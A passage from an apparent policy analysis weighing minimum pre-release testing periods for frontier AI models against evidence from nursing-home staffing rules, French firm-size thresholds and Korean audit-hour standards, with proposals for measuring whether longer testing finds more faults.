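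The type of staff may explain part of the difference. Lin (2014) used changes in eight states' minimums in 2000 and 2001 to estimate how each type of staff affects care. More time from registered nurses improved care considerably, while more time from aides had no detectable effect. This result holds only if the new laws affected care through staffing alone, but states that raise their minimums may also inspect homes more strictly.

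California had once given homes a reason to choose nurses. Its older formula counted each hour from a qualified nurse as two hours, but the minimum of 3.2 hours that began in 2000 dropped the doubling. Suppose a home is 32 hours short for the day, and an aide costs $15 an hour and a nurse $35:

| How the home makes up 32 hours | Hours worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aides | 32 | $480 |
| Nurses, counted once | 32 | $1,120 |
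| Nurses, counted twice | 16 | $560 |

Nurses cost the home more than twice as much as aides without the doubling, but only slightly more with it. A staffing floor for AI testing could likewise give extra weight to hours from people who have designed tests before, although officials would have to decide who qualifies.

The federal government tried a different solution in April 2024, when it adopted a minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. Homes would also have needed a registered nurse on site at all times. The separate minimum for registered nurses would have kept homes from using aides to meet the whole requirement.

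The government had planned to phase in these requirements over several years, but they never became a working national minimum. A federal judge in Texas struck down the main provisions in April 2025. Congress blocked enforcement that July until the end of September 2034, and CMS repealed the provisions in December. Homes must still have a registered nurse on duty for eight consecutive hours a day. LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for residents, calculates from federal data for the second quarter of 2025 that nine in ten homes were below their expected staffing, and that staffing across all homes averaged 25% below the expected level. It is unknown how much the repealed minimum would have changed that.

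### French firms that stay below 50 employees

Companies can also avoid a staffing rule by staying too small for it to apply. In France, many labour laws, such as the requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below that threshold. They estimated that the laws imposed a cost on firms equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

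That estimate depends on a model of how large the firms would otherwise have grown, and on accurate headcounts. In 2010 the French statisticians Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier compared the headcounts in tax filings with those in payroll declarations. The cluster of firms just below 50 employees was much weaker in the payroll data. Some firms may have stopped hiring at 49, but others probably just declared 49 while employing more. Nursing homes' own staffing figures also looked better than their payroll data.

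### Which findings apply to AI testing

The evidence on how companies respond applies to AI better than the evidence on quality.

| Finding | Does it apply to AI testing? |
|---|---|
| Minimums increase recorded hours | Probably, since a developer can easily add testing days to its schedule |
| Firms choose the cheapest hours that count | Very likely, because early checkpoints and junior testers cost less than finished models and experts |
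| Independent records correct self-reported figures | Very likely, and more easily, because computers already log access |
| Firms stay just below a threshold | Possibly for computing power, but hardly for company size |
| More hours improve quality by a given amount | No |

The gains in quality don't carry over to AI testing because the work is so different. An hour of nursing provides part of what the resident needs, but an hour of testing helps only if the tester learns something and the developer acts on it. Audits are a closer comparison, but auditors check companies against accounting rules that change slowly, whereas AI testers often look for abilities that no earlier model had.

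Nursing-home researchers can compare thousands of homes, but there are only about five frontier AI developers. At 25 releases a year, it would take 157 years to collect as many cases as Kim and Jeong had. These developers are far too large to escape a rule by keeping their spending below $1 billion, although they could still design individual models to stay below a computing threshold.

Korean officials review the standard hours every three years, while a developer on a 73-day cycle would release 15 models in that time. Asia Economy's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology* explains that, since 2025, audits that use digital tools to work more efficiently can qualify for lower standard hours. AI agents are likely to change testing faster than digital tools have changed auditing, so the Korean approach could work for AI only with much more frequent reviews.

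Korea has also changed who sets audit hours. Auditors earn more when audits take longer, and companies complained that the committee setting the hours favoured the profession. The government therefore cut the number of members that the accountants' institute recommends from nine to five, and the chair now comes from the financial supervisor's nominees. AI evaluators could have a similar interest in longer testing. Their association says that novel systems often need 20 business days, which may well be right, but evaluators shouldn't be the only people who set the minimum.

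The lack of an agreed measure of quality is the biggest obstacle. Auditing researchers have several measures, which gave conflicting results in Korea. For AI, even a simple count of dangerous abilities found before release is ambiguous, because a higher count could mean better testing or a more dangerous model.

### How to find out whether longer AI testing helps

A blind trial with planted faults, like the one that could show whether 12 days of testing are enough, would avoid that ambiguity, because researchers know in advance how many faults there are to find. Independent teams would search for them and log each discovery by date, hours worked and method. If researchers had planted 60 faults, a log might look like this (the numbers are invented):

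| Days of access | New faults found | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30 | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 12 | 70% |
| 11 to 20 | 6 | 80% |

Days 11 to 20 uncovered six faults, a seventh as many as the first ten days. Those later days could still be worthwhile if the six faults were the most dangerous. A log like this would also show whether late discoveries, such as those one tester reported for GPT-4, are common.

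The researchers should randomly assign teams 10 or 20 days and tell them at the start which they have. A team that knows it has 20 days may work more slowly or leave the hardest tests until last, so its total on day 10 could understate what a team with only 10 days could do. If 10-day teams found 60% of the faults and 20-day teams found 75%, each group would need roughly 150 attempts at finding a fault for researchers to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't chance. In practice they would need more, because attempts by the same team rely on the same people and tools and so aren't independent.

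Real models have an unknown number of faults, but two teams working separately can help estimate it. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. If the teams search independently, the estimated total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 14, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same AI agents and therefore miss the same things, so at least one team should use different tools.

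Researchers would need records from before and after a minimum takes effect to learn whether developers test more or avoid the rule. If developers tested more, the number of days testers had the final model should rise along with the recorded testing days. If they mostly avoided the rule, recorded days would cluster at exactly 20 while days with the final model barely changed, or developers would label more releases "updates".

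A simple comparison of dates would have the same weakness as the Korean studies, since newer models and tools would arrive during the same period. A legislator could reduce this problem by letting the regulator assign testing periods of 10 or 20 days by lot for the first two years. With 25 releases a year, each group would have about 25 models, enough to reveal a large change in developers' behaviour but probably not a small change in safety. The lottery would be unfair to a company that drew 20 days just before a rival drew 10, so each developer should get both periods equally often.

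Developers would need to start keeping these records at least a year before the rule took effect. The Korean researchers could compare audits before and after 2019 only because Korean companies already disclosed their audit hours.
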